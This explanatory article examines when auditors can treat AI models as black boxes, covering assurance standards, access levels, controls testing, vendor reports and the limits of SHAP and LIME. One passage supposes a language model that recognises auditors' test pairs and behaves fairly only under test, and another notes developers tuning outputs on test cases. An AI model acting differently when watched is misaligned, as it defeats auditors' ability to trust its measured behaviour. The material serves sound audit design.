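# When Auditors Can Treat an AI Model as a Black Box: Controls, Testing and the Inspection of Internals

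## What is an auditor asked to establish about a model?

In an AI audit, a qualified party checks claims about an AI system, or about the organisation that builds or uses it, against evidence and reports whether they hold. The system might be a bank's loan-scoring model, a recruiter's screening software or a general-purpose chatbot. An auditor can examine the documentation, the controls around the model (the organisation's procedures for preventing or catching errors, such as approvals, monitoring and human review), the model's behaviour under test, and the computations inside it. An auditor who treats the model as a black box leaves those computations unexamined. Whether that is acceptable now matters in practice because six AI companies have agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, as The Jerusalem Post reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline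 for external auditor*.

### The assurance engagement

*ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), issued by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), gives accountants a general template for checking claims that lie outside financial statements. It describes an assurance engagement, in which an independent practitioner gathers evidence and gives a conclusion on whether something meets stated criteria, so that other people can have more confidence in it.

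Every assurance engagement has at least three parties. The responsible party answers for what is being examined, the practitioner examines it, and the intended users rely on the report. For a loan-scoring model, these might be the bank, an audit firm and a financial regulator. According to *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* (Brown, 2026), AI work can split the roles further, with a specialist technical firm doing the measuring and a regulator both commissioning the engagement and relying on the result.

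Criteria are the benchmarks against which the audited matter is measured. Under the standard, they must be relevant to the users' decisions, complete enough to omit nothing that would change those decisions, reliable enough for different practitioners to reach reasonably consistent results, neutral, and understandable. Vague expectations do not qualify. Brown therefore argues that nobody can audit the claim that an AI system is fair, but an auditor can check whether its selection rates across demographic groups stay within a defined tolerance. Criteria that come from law or a recognised expert body are presumed suitable. According to Brown, most criteria for AI systems do not yet come from either source, so the auditor has to judge whether they are suitable before using them.

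The conclusion then needs sufficient appropriate evidence. Sufficient means there is enough of it, and appropriate means it is relevant and reliable. More evidence may not make up for poor evidence. Ten thousand extra test queries add little if none of them resembles a real loan application. The IAASB's rules of thumb for reliability, which it warns have exceptions, rank evidence from outside the organisation above evidence from inside it, what the practitioner observes directly above what someone tells the practitioner, and a record from the time above a later recollection. A written assurance from management is necessary but never enough by itself. An auditor who cannot open a model may still be able to meet the standard, because being unable to carry out a particular procedure does not count as a limitation on the audit if other procedures can supply sufficient appropriate evidence. A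 black-box audit therefore depends on whether other procedures can supply that evidence for the claim at hand.

How much evidence is enough also depends on the level of assurance. In a reasonable assurance engagement, the practitioner reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and states an opinion in positive form, for example that the bank's figures meet the criteria. Even this level falls short of certainty, partly because auditors test samples and most evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. In a limited assurance engagement, the practitioner does less work, accepts a higher risk, and reports only whether anything found suggests a material misstatement, meaning an error large enough to matter to users. The level of assurance does not change whether the criteria are suitable, and a practitioner who cannot find enough evidence for reasonable assurance may not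 switch to limited assurance for that reason.

### Tool, component or subject

People often confuse three situations when they discuss auditing and AI, and the auditor has to establish something different in each. One bank can illustrate all three.

An audit firm may itself use a model, for example to search the bank's payments for duplicates or missing approvals. EY, one of the large accounting firms, offers this use of analytics as transaction-level assurance. The audit firm gives no conclusion about the model, but it has to show that the model's flags are reliable enough to serve as evidence about the payments and that the model does not miss many of the errors it is meant to find. The firm can test both by rechecking a sample of payments by hand, including some that the model did not flag.

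In another engagement, the model belongs to the bank and is part of a process under audit. Suppose it estimates how many borrowers will default, and the bank uses the estimates to set the loan losses in its accounts. The audited claim is about the accounts, so the auditor needs to show that a materially wrong estimate would not enter them unnoticed. This may mean comparing past estimates with actual defaults, or testing the controls that would catch a bad estimate. The need remains if the bank bought the model from a supplier. BDO's *Obtaining Assurance Regarding Your AI Processes* tells clients that they must have internal controls over an AI system even when they have only integrated it. CPA Practice Advisor's *KPMG Boosts AI Trust Services with New AI Assurance Offerings* lists a check on AI updates that affect financial reporting controls separately from formal assurance over an AI system.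 Both documents describe services for sale and have no authority as rules, but the distinction between auditing a process that uses a model and auditing the model itself is correct.

The model can also be the subject of the audit. The report then gives a conclusion about the model or its management, and the report's users want to know, for example, whether a bank's lending decisions treat applicants acceptably. ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, advises practitioners to settle first what they are assuring: the design process, the controls, the training data, the model's decisions in general, or a single decision. An opinion on one of these does not cover the others. Most of the argument about black boxes concerns audits of this kind, because when a model only feeds a set of accounts, the auditor has other ways to check the accounts.

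### Access to the model

What an auditor can test depends on what the developer lets the auditor see. A very small neural network makes the differences concrete. Let it score a loan application from two numbers, the applicant's income in tens of thousands of euros and the number of missed payments. It first computes two intermediate values, replacing any negative result with zero:

A = income − missed payments

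B = 2 × missed payments − income

It then computes a score, 3 × A − 2 × B, and rejects the application if the score is below zero. For an applicant with an income of 4 who has missed 3 payments, A is 1, B is 2 and the score is −1, so the network rejects the application. If the same applicant had missed only 1 payment, A would be 3, B would be 0 and the score would be 9, so the network would approve it.

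The multipliers in these formulas (1, −1, 2, −1, 3 and −2) are the weights. Training sets them, and they stay the same for every applicant. A and B are activations, which are numbers the network computes while it processes one input. Large language models have billions of weights, and their activations come without labels. Even in this small example, somebody has to work out that B measures something like missed payments out of proportion to income.

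*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) sorts the kinds of access an auditor can have. It takes three of its terms from software testing and adds outside-the-box access.

| Access | What the auditor gets | In the loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Chooses inputs and sees outputs, nothing more | Enters 4 and 3, sees "reject" |
| Grey-box | Black-box access plus some internal information, such as output probabilities or selected activations | Also sees the score of −1, or the value of B |
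| White-box | Full access to weights and activations, including the ability to modify the model | Sets B to 0, sees the score rise to 3 and the rejection become an approval |
| Outside-the-box | Information about how people built and use the model: code, training data, records, staff | Reads which past loans served as training data and who approved the release |

An auditor can have outside-the-box access alone or together with any of the other kinds. For example, an auditor who has a complete set of training records but cannot query the model has outside-the-box access without black-box access.

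Sources use the table's labels differently. The glossary of *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for auditing the leading AI companies, counts training data as part of white-box access, whereas Casper and colleagues class it as outside-the-box access. The same glossary treats a model's raw output values and written-out reasoning as grey-box information, yet the proposal's lowest assurance level includes both alongside what it calls black-box access. Readers of an audit report therefore learn more from a list of what the auditor received than from the label. Researchers also disagree about whether black-box access, the most restricted kind, is enough. Casper and colleagues find it insufficient for rigorous audits, while Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, regard it as the minimum that every auditor should have, adequate for some purposes but not others.

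### Claims about outcomes, process and mechanism

Much of that disagreement depends on which claim is being audited. Calling a loan-scoring model "fair" can mean at least three things, any of which can be true while the others are false. "Approval rates differ by less than 2 points between groups" is a claim about outcomes. "Every release was reviewed" is a claim about process. "The model does not use applicants' ethnicity" is a claim about mechanism, or how the model arrives at its decisions.

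To test the outcome claim, the auditor needs a large enough sample of decisions and a record of each applicant's group. Suppose the bank approves about 60 per cent of applicants. If the auditor compares 1,000 decisions from each group, the measured gap has a margin of error of about 4.3 points in either direction at 95 per cent confidence, so even a measured gap of zero could not establish that the true gap is below 2 points. With 10,000 decisions from each group, the margin shrinks to about 1.4 points, and a measured gap of half a point would support the claim.

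The result of an audit also depends on the starting presumption. Cen and Alur propose treating an audit as a statistical hypothesis test, in which the null hypothesis works like a legal presumption and the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to overturn it. Suppose the auditor measures a gap of 1 point in the smaller sample. With the same data, an auditor who presumes that the bank complies will let the claim stand, while one who presumes that it does not will refuse to confirm it. New York City's Local Law 144 requires an outcome audit of this general type. An independent auditor must test automated hiring tools for disparate impact every year, and a summary of the result must be public.

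An auditor can do all of this without looking inside the model, but the decisions tested must come from the same system that handles real applications. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns of configuration drift, in which changes to filters, instructions or connected tools alter a system's behaviour although the model stays the same. If the bank raises the score needed for approval a week after the test, the measured approval rates no longer describe the system in use.

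An auditor cannot test the process claim by querying the model, because its outputs don't show whether a committee met before its release. The auditor needs the list of releases, the review record for each, and independent evidence that the list is complete, such as the logs of the servers that run the model. The auditor also needs to check the dates, since a review signed after the release does not support the claim. Auditors are used to this work, and audits tend to drift towards it. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires independent audits of very large online platforms. Brown, whose firm lobbied for the use of ISAE 3000 in these audits, reports that most of the requirements turned out to be procedural. Criteria for how the platforms' algorithms behave were largely missing, and each audit firm had to construct its own. Certification to ISO 42001, an international standard for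 managing AI within an organisation, has the same limit. It can show users of a loan model that the bank's management system meets the standard, but not that the model is unbiased.

Compact's *AI Assurance strategies for black box models* combines the two kinds of work in a fictional case about a lender whose SmartLoan-App approves applicants, rejects them or passes them to staff. Its auditors examine governance, data quality and human oversight, and run statistical tests on the outputs. This is a sensible programme for checking claims about outcomes and process. The lender also gives rejected applicants explanations such as "with 500 euros more income a month you would have been approved". Such an explanation can be accurate about the outputs without showing whether the applicant's neighbourhood counted against them.

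That open question is about mechanism, and approval rates do not settle it. A bank could equalise its approval rates by setting a different cut-off score for each ethnic group. The outcome claim would then hold because the system used ethnicity. Conversely, a model that uses only income will approve the groups at different rates if their incomes differ. Casper and colleagues similarly argue that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its underlying reasoning remains biased, and that a developer who knows the tests can adjust the outputs on the test cases without fixing the flaw.

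Documents do not settle the question either. ICAEW suggests two checks for gender bias in a credit model: resubmit applications with only the gender reversed and see whether decisions change, and review the records of how the developer removed gender, and proxies such as first names, from the training data. Both are worth doing, but once the model no longer receives gender as an input, reversing it cannot change any decision, and the model will pass the first check even if it infers gender from occupation and shopping habits. The same problem arises when a model can infer ethnicity from postcode. The auditor wants to know whether the model has an internal variable for ethnicity, meaning a quantity represented in its activations, and whether that variable affects the score. In the small network above, an auditor with white-box access could look for such a variable and set it to zero, as was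 done with B in the table.

If the lender uses a language model, the auditor can also read the model's stated reasons for its decisions. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) tested how far to trust such reasons by having models act as loan officers, recruiters and admissions staff, with 2,500 synthetic applications in the loan task. The researchers searched for factors that significantly shifted the decisions but were largely unmentioned in the stated reasoning, and found some in the hiring task. So a written rationale that never mentions ethnicity is weak evidence that ethnicity played no part. The study also shows that behaviour can be strong evidence against a claim about mechanism. If changing one factor reliably changes the decision, the auditor can conclude, without inspecting activations, that the model uses that factor. Confirming that a factor has no influence is much harder from outside,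 because the auditor can try only some of the possible inputs.

A second mechanism claim, that a model's good behaviour does not depend on detecting a test, is even harder to check by testing. Suppose the language model recognises that pairs of applications identical except for the name come from an auditor, and treats those pairs alike for that reason. Its results would look as even-handed as those of an unbiased model, and testing more such pairs would not tell the two models apart. The auditor would need test cases that the model cannot distinguish from real applications, records of its decisions on real applications, or evidence from its internals about whether it detects the test and whether that changes its behaviour.

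## When do auditing standards allow reliance on controls around a system?

Accountants faced a version of the black-box question when companies moved their ledgers onto computers. An auditor could audit "around the computer", which means comparing the input documents with the output records and ignoring the program in between. CPA Ireland, a professional body for accountants, describes this as the historical approach. The auditor could also audit "through the computer", which means testing the processing, for example by entering a transaction whose correct result the auditor already knows.

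An auditor who audits around the computer infers that the processing is reliable if the outputs agree with the inputs. This is reasonable for a company with a few hundred paper invoices and a printed ledger. It fails for a company that keeps no paper, because the system itself made the only record of what went in. The auditor also cannot find a sale that the program dropped, since it left no entry to select. CPA Ireland links the change of approach to real-time systems, which process each transaction as it happens. In the Journal of Accountancy in 1998, Lanza warned that printing out electronic data and reading the pages might no longer be enough. He recommended software that searches the raw data and called this auditing through the computer too, although such software examines the records and need not test the program that produced them.

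An auditor can audit through the computer with only black-box access, by entering a test transaction and checking the result. This is often enough for ordinary software, because auditing standards link the test to controls around the program.

### From understanding the system to testing its controls

The International Standards on Auditing (ISAs) govern audits of financial statements in many countries. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of listed companies, and its standard *AS 2201* covers audits of a company's internal controls over financial reporting. These standards apply when a model, such as the bank's default model, is part of a process that produces accounts. Their reasoning about when one test of a program is enough also applies to engagements whose subject is the model itself, although the standards do not govern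 those engagements.

Under ISA 315, whose Indian version is *SA 315* (2023), the auditor starts by learning how information flows through the company's systems and where an error could enter the accounts. The auditor then identifies the relevant software, what could go wrong with it (such as an unauthorised change to a program or its data), and the general IT controls that address those risks. These controls cover access, changes and operation, and they keep software working as it did when tested. The auditor must judge whether they are well designed and whether the company has put them in place. None of this requires reading code. AS 2201 recommends a walkthrough, in which the auditor follows one transaction from its origin to the financial records and questions staff at each important processing step.

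*ISA 330* then governs how the auditor responds to the risks. The auditor can look for errors in the accounts directly, for example by checking recorded invoices against the originals, which is called a substantive procedure. The auditor can also test the controls that should prevent or catch the errors. The auditor must test controls when planning to rely on them, or when substantive procedures alone cannot give sufficient appropriate evidence. Substantive procedures are likely to fall short if a company sells millions of downloads and keeps no record of them outside its own systems, because comparing one of its records with another cannot reveal an error that the system put into both.

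ISA 330 requires auditors to test a control by more than asking staff whether it works. They must establish how the company applied the control during the period, how consistently, and by whom or by what means. The more they rely on a control, the more persuasive their evidence must be. They must also consider whether the control depends on other controls. A check inside a program, for example, usually depends on the controls over who can change the program.

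AS 2201 ranks the possible tests of a control from weakest to strongest: inquiry, observation, inspection of documents, and re-performance of the control by the auditor. It also requires auditors to test a control directly rather than infer that it is effective from finding no errors in the accounts, since there may have been no errors for the control to catch.

### Carrying a test forward

Auditors test manual controls repeatedly because a person can apply a control correctly one month and forget it the next. Human failure generally does not cause a fully automated control to break down, so AS 2201 allows benchmarking, which means testing the control once to set a baseline and relying on that result in later years without repeating the test. General controls over program changes, access and computer operations must be effective, and the auditor must keep testing them and verify that the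 automated control has not changed since the baseline.

The consultancy Protiviti (2022) describes how this works for a three-way match, in which accounting software compares an invoice with the purchase order and the record of goods received. The tester reviews the tolerances in the software's settings, then enters one case that should pass and one that should fail. With a 2 per cent tolerance on a €1,000 order, these could be invoices for €1,010 and €1,030. If the general IT controls hold, the company can also rely on those two results in the following year's testing, however many invoices the software handles.

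Under AS 2201, the case for benchmarking is stronger if the auditor can match the control to a defined program, if the software rarely changes, and if a reliable report lists when the programs in use were compiled, which can show that nobody has replaced them. Benchmarking can work especially well for purchased software if the vendor gives customers no means of changing the source code. The baseline expires after a period that AS 2201 leaves to the auditor's judgement. ISA 330 requires a new test of an unchanged control at least once in every third audit, and every year if the control addresses a significant risk.

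### Why one test of an interest calculation is enough

Suppose a bank's program takes an interest rate from a table and computes

interest = balance × annual rate × days ÷ 360

The auditor calculates by hand that a €10,000 balance at 6 per cent accrues €150 in interest over 90 days, and the program returns the same figure. From this one loan, the auditor concludes that the program calculates interest correctly on all 400,000 loans of this type. That conclusion depends on three premises.

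One condition for relying on controls around a system is that the same input gives the same output. If the program returned €150 on some runs and €140 on others, an auditor could not tell from a single run what it had charged the customer.

Another is that neither the program nor the data it uses has changed. If somebody changes the rate in the table to 5 per cent, the code stays the same but the program charges €125. AS 2201 uses a rate table to illustrate this dependency.

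The remaining premise, and the most important, is that somebody specified the program's logic, so the auditor can compare the program with a written rule. Repeatable output and an unchanged program guarantee only that the tested loan would get the same result again. The auditor needs the rule to extend that result to other loans, such as one of €37,250 over 41 days. Without it, the auditor could not exclude a program that always charges a quarter of the annual rate, which would also have returned €150 for the tested loan. An auditor who knows the formula can look for it in the program's documentation, or test a second loan of a different length to tell the two programs apart.

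The rule also determines how many tests the auditor needs. If overdue loans carry a penalty rate, the program has a separate branch for them, and that branch needs its own test. A rule can contain hidden assumptions too. AS 2201 gives an example in which a control's designers assumed that a file would hold only positive amounts, so the control stops being effective once negative amounts appear.

The guidance in ISA 330 relies on the same premises. It treats IT processing as inherently consistent, so an auditor may not need to test an automated control more extensively unless the program or its permanent data change.

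### A language model that classifies invoices

In the next example, a language model replaces the calculation. A company receives 200,000 supplier invoices a year, worth €100 million in total. The model reads each one and records it either as a repair, which reduces this year's profit by the full amount, or as equipment, whose cost the company spreads over several years. It misclassifies 0.5 per cent of the invoices, or 1,000 a year, but the auditor does not know this.

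A model that gets one invoice in 200 wrong will pass a test of a single invoice 99.5 per cent of the time, so a pass barely distinguishes it from a model that makes no mistakes. Even a model that gets one invoice in ten wrong would pass nine times out of ten. If the auditor tested 25 invoices, the first model would still show no errors 88 per cent of the time. The auditor would need to test hundreds to put a useful upper limit on the error rate.

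An error rate of 0.5 per cent does not by itself disqualify the model. Under AS 2201, a control can be effective even if it sometimes fails, and a clerk might make more errors. But the argument for testing an automated control only once no longer holds.

| Premise | Interest program | Language model | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same input gives the same output | Holds | Fails if the system chooses words partly at random | Fixed settings and a stored record of each answer |
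| The program has not changed | Holds if general IT controls work | Fails if anyone updates the model, its instructions or the list of accounts | Frozen versions, with controls over changes |
| Somebody specified the logic | Holds, because there is a formula | Fails, because training produced the logic | None; output checks or larger samples have to take its place |

Language models usually generate text by choosing among likely words partly at random, so the same invoice can get different classifications on different runs. The company can turn this randomness off, although small numerical differences caused by how servers group requests may still change an occasional answer. The accounts do not depend on repeatability, because the company classifies each invoice once and stores the answer, which the auditor can check. Perfect repeatability would not remove the errors, because the model would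 misclassify the same 1,000 invoices on every run.

Freezing the system helps more. If the company fixes the model version, instructions, settings and list of accounts, general IT controls can protect them all as they protect the bank's rate table. But those controls cannot keep the invoices the same, and if the company starts buying from suppliers in another country, last year's error rate may no longer apply. Deloitte's *An auditor's mindset in an AI-driven world* also warns that even subtle changes in the data over time can shift outputs. Ordinary software has this problem too, as the example of the negative amounts shows, but an auditor who can read the rule can predict which inputs will make it fail.

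The premise that no procedure can restore is that the system follows specified logic. As Deloitte explains, AI models infer the rules they apply instead of following pre-programmed ones. The company can include an accounting policy in the model's instructions, but this specifies the task, not how the model carries it out. If the model correctly classifies an invoice for a replacement pump, the auditor still does not know how it will classify one that combines a pump with a maintenance contract, and there is no list of branches to test.

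Without a rule to test, the auditor can measure the error rate on a larger sample of invoices, drawn at random from the whole year, much as for a clerk's work. The size of the errors also matters. If they are spread evenly across the €100 million, they affect about €500,000, which is below a materiality threshold of, say, €1 million. But if 100 of them involve machines worth €20,000 each, those alone misclassify €2 million. The auditor should therefore sample large invoices separately. Errors may also cluster by supplier, since an invoice layout that causes an error once will probably do so every month.

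When a company checks a model's outputs, the auditor can rely on that check instead of on the model. Suppose an accountant reviews every invoice of €5,000 or more, and there are 4,000 of them, worth €60 million. Ordinary software routes the invoices, so the auditor can test the rule with one invoice on each side of the threshold and benchmark the result. The accountant's review is a manual control, so the auditor needs to test a sample of reviews. If the model's error rate is 0.5 per cent, about 20 of the 4,000 invoices should contain mistakes, and a reviewer who sees one mistake in 200 may stop looking carefully. The auditor can re-perform some of the reviews, or ask the company to add deliberately misclassified invoices without telling the accountant.

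Even a perfect review leaves the 196,000 smaller invoices, worth €40 million, unchecked. About 980 of them will be wrong. If the errors are spread evenly by value, they affect €200,000, but if they all fall on invoices just under €5,000, they affect nearly €4.9 million. Under AS 2201, a control can compensate for a weakness elsewhere only if it is precise enough to prevent or detect a material error. The company would need to lower the review threshold, or the auditor would need evidence from a sample that the errors are not concentrated just below €5,000.

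The auditor can also bypass the model by comparing a sample of the original invoices with their recorded classifications. This old method works here because the invoices exist outside the system and a person can recognise the right classification. It can support the claim that the accounts are correct, but not the claim that the company's controls over classification are effective, because AS 2201 requires direct tests of those controls.

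### The revisions of 2025 and 2026

The IAASB is revising the ISA rules. Its *Strengthening the Risk-Based Audit Framework* (2026) opened a consultation on 5 August 2026 on new versions of ISA 330 and two related standards, with comments due by 15 December. The board's work plan, updated in March (IAASB, 2026), targets late 2027 for the final text. The new rules would apply to periods beginning about 18 months after approval, according to the Australian standard-setter's consultation paper, *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (AUASB, 2026). That would be around the middle of 2029.

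At present, ISA 330 requires some substantive work on every material class of transactions, however low the risk. The draft would remove this requirement, which *Audit evidence & Risk response* (2026), from New Zealand's standard-setter, the XRB, calls a significant change. The draft also makes explicit that tests of controls alone can be an adequate response, but only if the risk is not significant, it is not near the top of the scale before the auditor considers controls, and the controls reduce it to an acceptably low level.

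Today, an auditor who wrongly assumes that the invoice model works consistently must still do some substantive work on the company's purchases, and may find the errors that way. Under the draft, an auditor who judged the risk to be low could rely on controls alone, so the same mistake would be more likely to go unnoticed. The XRB expects that auditors who do this may have to document their judgement more fully.

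In its consultation paper, the AUASB asks whether respondents support the draft's new guidance on how emerging technologies may affect the consistency of automated controls. The guidance suggests that the IAASB no longer assumes every automated system operates consistently. A separate rule for AI is unlikely, because the board has concluded that standards should be based on principles rather than particular technologies, as the IAASB's *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026) explains.

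The American changes are narrower. The PCAOB (2024) amended its standards on audit evidence for financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. Under the amended standards, auditors who test a company's controls over electronic information should include general IT controls and automated controls where these apply. An amended AS 2201 takes effect on 15 December 2026. It revises one paragraph on planning and adds another, but does not change the benchmarking rules.

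### When the model belongs to a vendor

Many companies send data to a model on a vendor's servers and receive the answers through an interface. ISA 402 already covers companies that outsource work relevant to their accounts, such as payroll, and it allows a company's auditor to use a report from another auditor who has tested the provider's controls. AS 2201 has similar rules for services that are part of the company's information system. An interface that determines how a company records its invoices is such a service, so the auditor has to consider the vendor's activities when deciding what evidence to obtain.

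The model's vendor is only partly comparable to a payroll bureau. A bureau runs a defined process and can commit to a specific objective, such as applying the current tax tables. The vendor sells a general-purpose system, and the customer writes the instructions and decides what counts as equipment, so the vendor may have no control for ensuring that invoices are classified correctly. It therefore makes sense to treat the vendor as an outside service provider for hosting, security and changes to the model, but the customer still has to establish whether the classifications are accurate.

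Benchmarking suits some purchased software because changes to it are unlikely. A model used through a vendor's interface is similar only if the vendor offers a fixed version and keeps it available. Customers cannot alter the model, but the vendor hosting it can replace it for all of them overnight.

Auditors usually get evidence about a provider from a System and Organization Controls (SOC) report, which follows a scheme set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A SOC 1 report covers controls relevant to customers' financial reporting. A SOC 2 report covers security and, if the provider chooses, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Either can be a Type 1 report, which covers the design of the controls at one date, or a Type 2 report, which also tests whether they worked over a period. Under AS 2201, a report without such tests does not provide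 evidence that the controls operated effectively.

Suppose the vendor has a clean Type 2 SOC 2 report for January to September, and the invoice company's financial year ends in December. Depending on its scope, the report can support the claims that only authorised staff could alter the model and that the vendor tested and approved each change under its own procedures. It does not cover October to December, so the auditor has to ask about changes in those months and may need further evidence. The vendor may also have assumed in the report that customers have their own controls, such as limits on who can edit the model's instructions, and the auditor has to check that the company applies them. The report may also exclude the cloud provider whose servers run the model.

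A SOC report of this kind does not establish how many invoices the model classifies correctly. Even the processing integrity category concerns whether the system meets the vendor's own commitments, and the vendor may have promised only to return a complete response to the right customer. An update can also pass every approval and still change how the model classifies invoices. The vendor's controls would have worked and the SOC report would be accurate, but the auditor's earlier test of the model would no longer apply.

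AS 2201 also allows auditors to test the company's own controls over the service, such as independently re-performing selected items. An accountant could classify 100 random invoices a month without seeing the model's answers, then compare the two sets of classifications. At an error rate of 0.5 per cent, the model would misclassify one of these invoices about every two months. If an update in November raised the rate to 5 per cent, the next comparison would show about five errors, even if the vendor had not announced the update.

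## What does guidance for AI models accept in place of understanding their internals?

An auditor can test a program that calculates interest just once because somebody wrote down the rule it follows. Nobody can write down such a rule for a language model, so regulators and professional bodies have had to decide what auditors and banks may rely on instead. Some of the most detailed guidance comes from the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in the UK. It covers tools that audit firms use in their own work, not models on which the firms give an opinion.

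### Explaining what a tool does

The FRC's *AI in audit* (2025) sets out what firms should document about AI tools. It defines explainability as the extent to which people can understand a tool's behaviour or decisions, rather than its inner mechanics. For neural networks in particular, the FRC accepts approximate or after-the-fact explanations of how inputs influence outputs. How much explanation a tool needs depends on its use. The guidance is not prescriptive, and firms still have to comply only with the auditing and quality management standards.

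A firm may document less about an AI tool if the auditor checks its outputs. For example, a language model might research a client's business environment, and the auditor might check everything it reports against the cited sources. The auditor's evidence then comes from those sources, regardless of which tool found them.

In the FRC's main example, an audit firm wants to find potentially fraudulent journals, the entries that record transactions in a company's ledger, at a listed retailer. Firms usually filter journals with fixed rules, such as flagging unusual posting times or amounts. This firm adds a model to pick out entries that are unusual compared with the rest. It considers a statistical model that needs no training and a neural network trained on the retailer's own records. With either, it wants auditors to see which features made an entry look unusual, because that tells them what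 to check next. For the neural network, this requires an added technique such as SHAP or LIME, which estimate how much each input feature influenced an output. The FRC notes that the techniques the firm chooses explain the relationship between inputs and outputs, not the network's true internal processing.

The firm runs rule-based checks alongside the model. If staff consistently post transactions to an unusual account, those entries resemble one another and the model may miss them. The firm combines the results of the model and the checks into a weighted score, and requires auditors to follow up every entry above a threshold. It also freezes the neural network before use so that it does not keep learning during live audits.

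In the example, the tool flags some journals because their values are uncommon for entries with that description posted at that time. The auditors find that the values are correct. From the tool's explanation, they realise that the unflagged journals with the same description may be the odd ones. They examine those too and discover that the retailer recorded the wrong description for genuine transactions. The auditors need to know only which features raised the score, and they base their conclusion about fraud on evidence about the transactions.

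### What SHAP and LIME explain

SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) takes the difference between a model's output for one case and its output for a reference case, and divides it among the input features. For example, the small loan network described earlier computes A = income − missed payments and B = 2 × missed payments − income, replaces negative values of A and B with zero, and gives a score of 3 × A − 2 × B. Suppose the rejected applicant has an income of 4 and 3 missed payments, and the reference applicant has an income of 6 and 1 missed payment. SHAP also needs the scores for the two mixed cases, which each combine one applicant's income with the other's missed payments.

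| Case | Income | Missed payments | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference applicant | 6 | 1 | 15 |
| Only income changed | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| Only missed payments changed | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Rejected applicant | 4 | 3 | −1 |

The two applicants' scores differ by 16 points. Changing income lowers the score by 6 points if done before changing missed payments and by 10 points if done after, an average of 8. The same calculation for missed payments also gives 8, so SHAP attributes half the difference to each feature. With more features, SHAP averages over all possible orders of changing them, and it normally uses many reference cases.

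LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, creates many slightly altered versions of a case, collects the model's outputs for them, and fits a simple formula to the results. Close to the rejected applicant, the formula is

score = 5 × income − 7 × missed payments

Close to an applicant with the same income and only 1 missed payment, it is

score = 3 × income − 3 × missed payments

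Each formula is accurate near its own applicant, but neither contains A or B.

These techniques cannot reveal the computation inside the network, because a different network can produce the same outputs. Suppose an alternative network never computes A. It computes C = missed payments − income, again replacing negative results with zero, and its score is

3 × income − 3 × missed payments + 3 × C − 2 × B

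This equals the original network's score for every possible applicant. For the rejected applicant, it gives 12 − 9 + 0 − 4 = −1. SHAP and LIME, as described here, use only inputs and outputs, so they give the same explanations for both networks even though the networks' internal quantities differ.

SHAP values depend only on a model's inputs and outputs, so they have limited value for claims about how the model works internally. Suppose one loan model infers ethnicity from the postcode and another uses the postcode directly. If the two always give the same scores, SHAP attributes the same number of points to the postcode in both.

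SHAP's figures also depend on the reference case. If the reference applicant has an income of 4 and 1 missed payment, SHAP attributes the whole 10-point difference to missed payments and none to income, although neither the model nor the rejected applicant has changed. An audit report that quotes SHAP values should therefore state the reference cases. Both techniques may run the model on impossible cases, such as a 20-year-old with 25 years of employment, and the outputs for those cases affect the explanation.

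These weaknesses do little harm in the journal example, because the auditors use the explanation as a lead and then check the transactions. They matter much more if a lender offers SHAP values as proof that ethnicity played no part in its decisions, since no invoice or bank statement could confirm this.

### Safeguards that can offset one another

The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), issued in March, covers language models and agentic systems, which carry out several steps towards a goal with some autonomy. According to the FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance factsheet*, a working group that included eight audit firms helped develop the guidance, which is meant to codify good practice the regulator has seen. It therefore reflects what large firms already find workable.

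The guidance describes three risks to audit quality. A tool's output may be deficient, for example because a language model omits a contract clause or invents one. Staff may also misuse a sound output. If a tool correctly summarises the leases in a set of contracts, an auditor may mistake this for a summary of the full contracts and not look for other obligations. Finally, the firm's methodology may overstate what the output can prove, so auditors who follow it still fail to meet the standards.

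Firms can reduce the risk of deficient output in four ways:

- **Design:** the firm can split a task into smaller steps, require the model to cite its sources, or give it a calculator.
- **Certification:** before release, the firm checks that the tool works for a particular use.
- **Staff education and governance:** the firm trains staff and sets rules on when and how they may use the tool.
- **Human review:** people check the final outputs, or oversee an agentic system at set points while it runs.

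When the firm certifies a tool, it normally evaluates the tool's inputs and internal logic as well as testing its outputs. If the firm buys a language model, it usually cannot obtain the training data, and the supplier may not disclose the internal logic. The FRC does not treat either gap as a reason in itself to reject the model, but says that the firm may need to adjust its testing. Tests may cover ordinary cases, edge cases and known weaknesses. They may also need to cover a diverse range of cases, because it is hard to predict where an opaque tool will do badly. The FRC leaves the minimum number of tests and the maximum error rate to professional judgement.

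Strong safeguards in one area can justify lighter ones in another. The FRC accepts that staff may review a tool's outputs less extensively if the tool consistently does well in testing and they are trained and use it properly. If staff write their own prompts, central testing gives less confidence in the outputs, so more review may be appropriate. But extra review can make up for weak testing only if reviewers can recognise the errors, and good test results justify lighter review only if the test cases resemble the real ones.

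The FRC also allows a firm to accept deficient outputs more often if the audit as a whole would still be less likely to miss a misstatement than with other procedures. A tool that reads 1,000 contracts and overlooks a tenth of the risky ones may still serve the audit better than a person who reads 60 contracts chosen at random. The argument is sound, but it depends on a good estimate of how many risky contracts the tool overlooks.

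### A tool that selects contracts

The longer of the FRC's two examples shows how hard that estimate is to obtain. Auditors often check revenue by testing a sample of contracts. In the example, a hypothetical firm builds a tool to select the contracts whose revenue is most likely to be misstated.

The tool divides each contract into numbered passages, and a language model extracts those that may indicate risk. Some indicators, such as a refund clause or a bonus, only have to be present. Others need judgement, such as whether control of the goods passes to the customer over time, and the model evaluates each with a separate prompt. If the model's output signals uncertainty, the tool refers the question to an auditor. Ordinary software then calculates a risk score for each contract, and the auditors test every contract above a threshold.

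Suppose a contingent payment adds 3 points, a refund right adds 2, and the auditors test contracts that score above 4. A contract with both features scores 5, so they test it. If the model misses the refund right because the contract calls it a "price adjustment", the score falls to 3 and nobody tests the contract. The firm could make up for such errors by lowering the threshold to 2, but the auditors would then also have to test every contract that has a contingent payment and no refund right.

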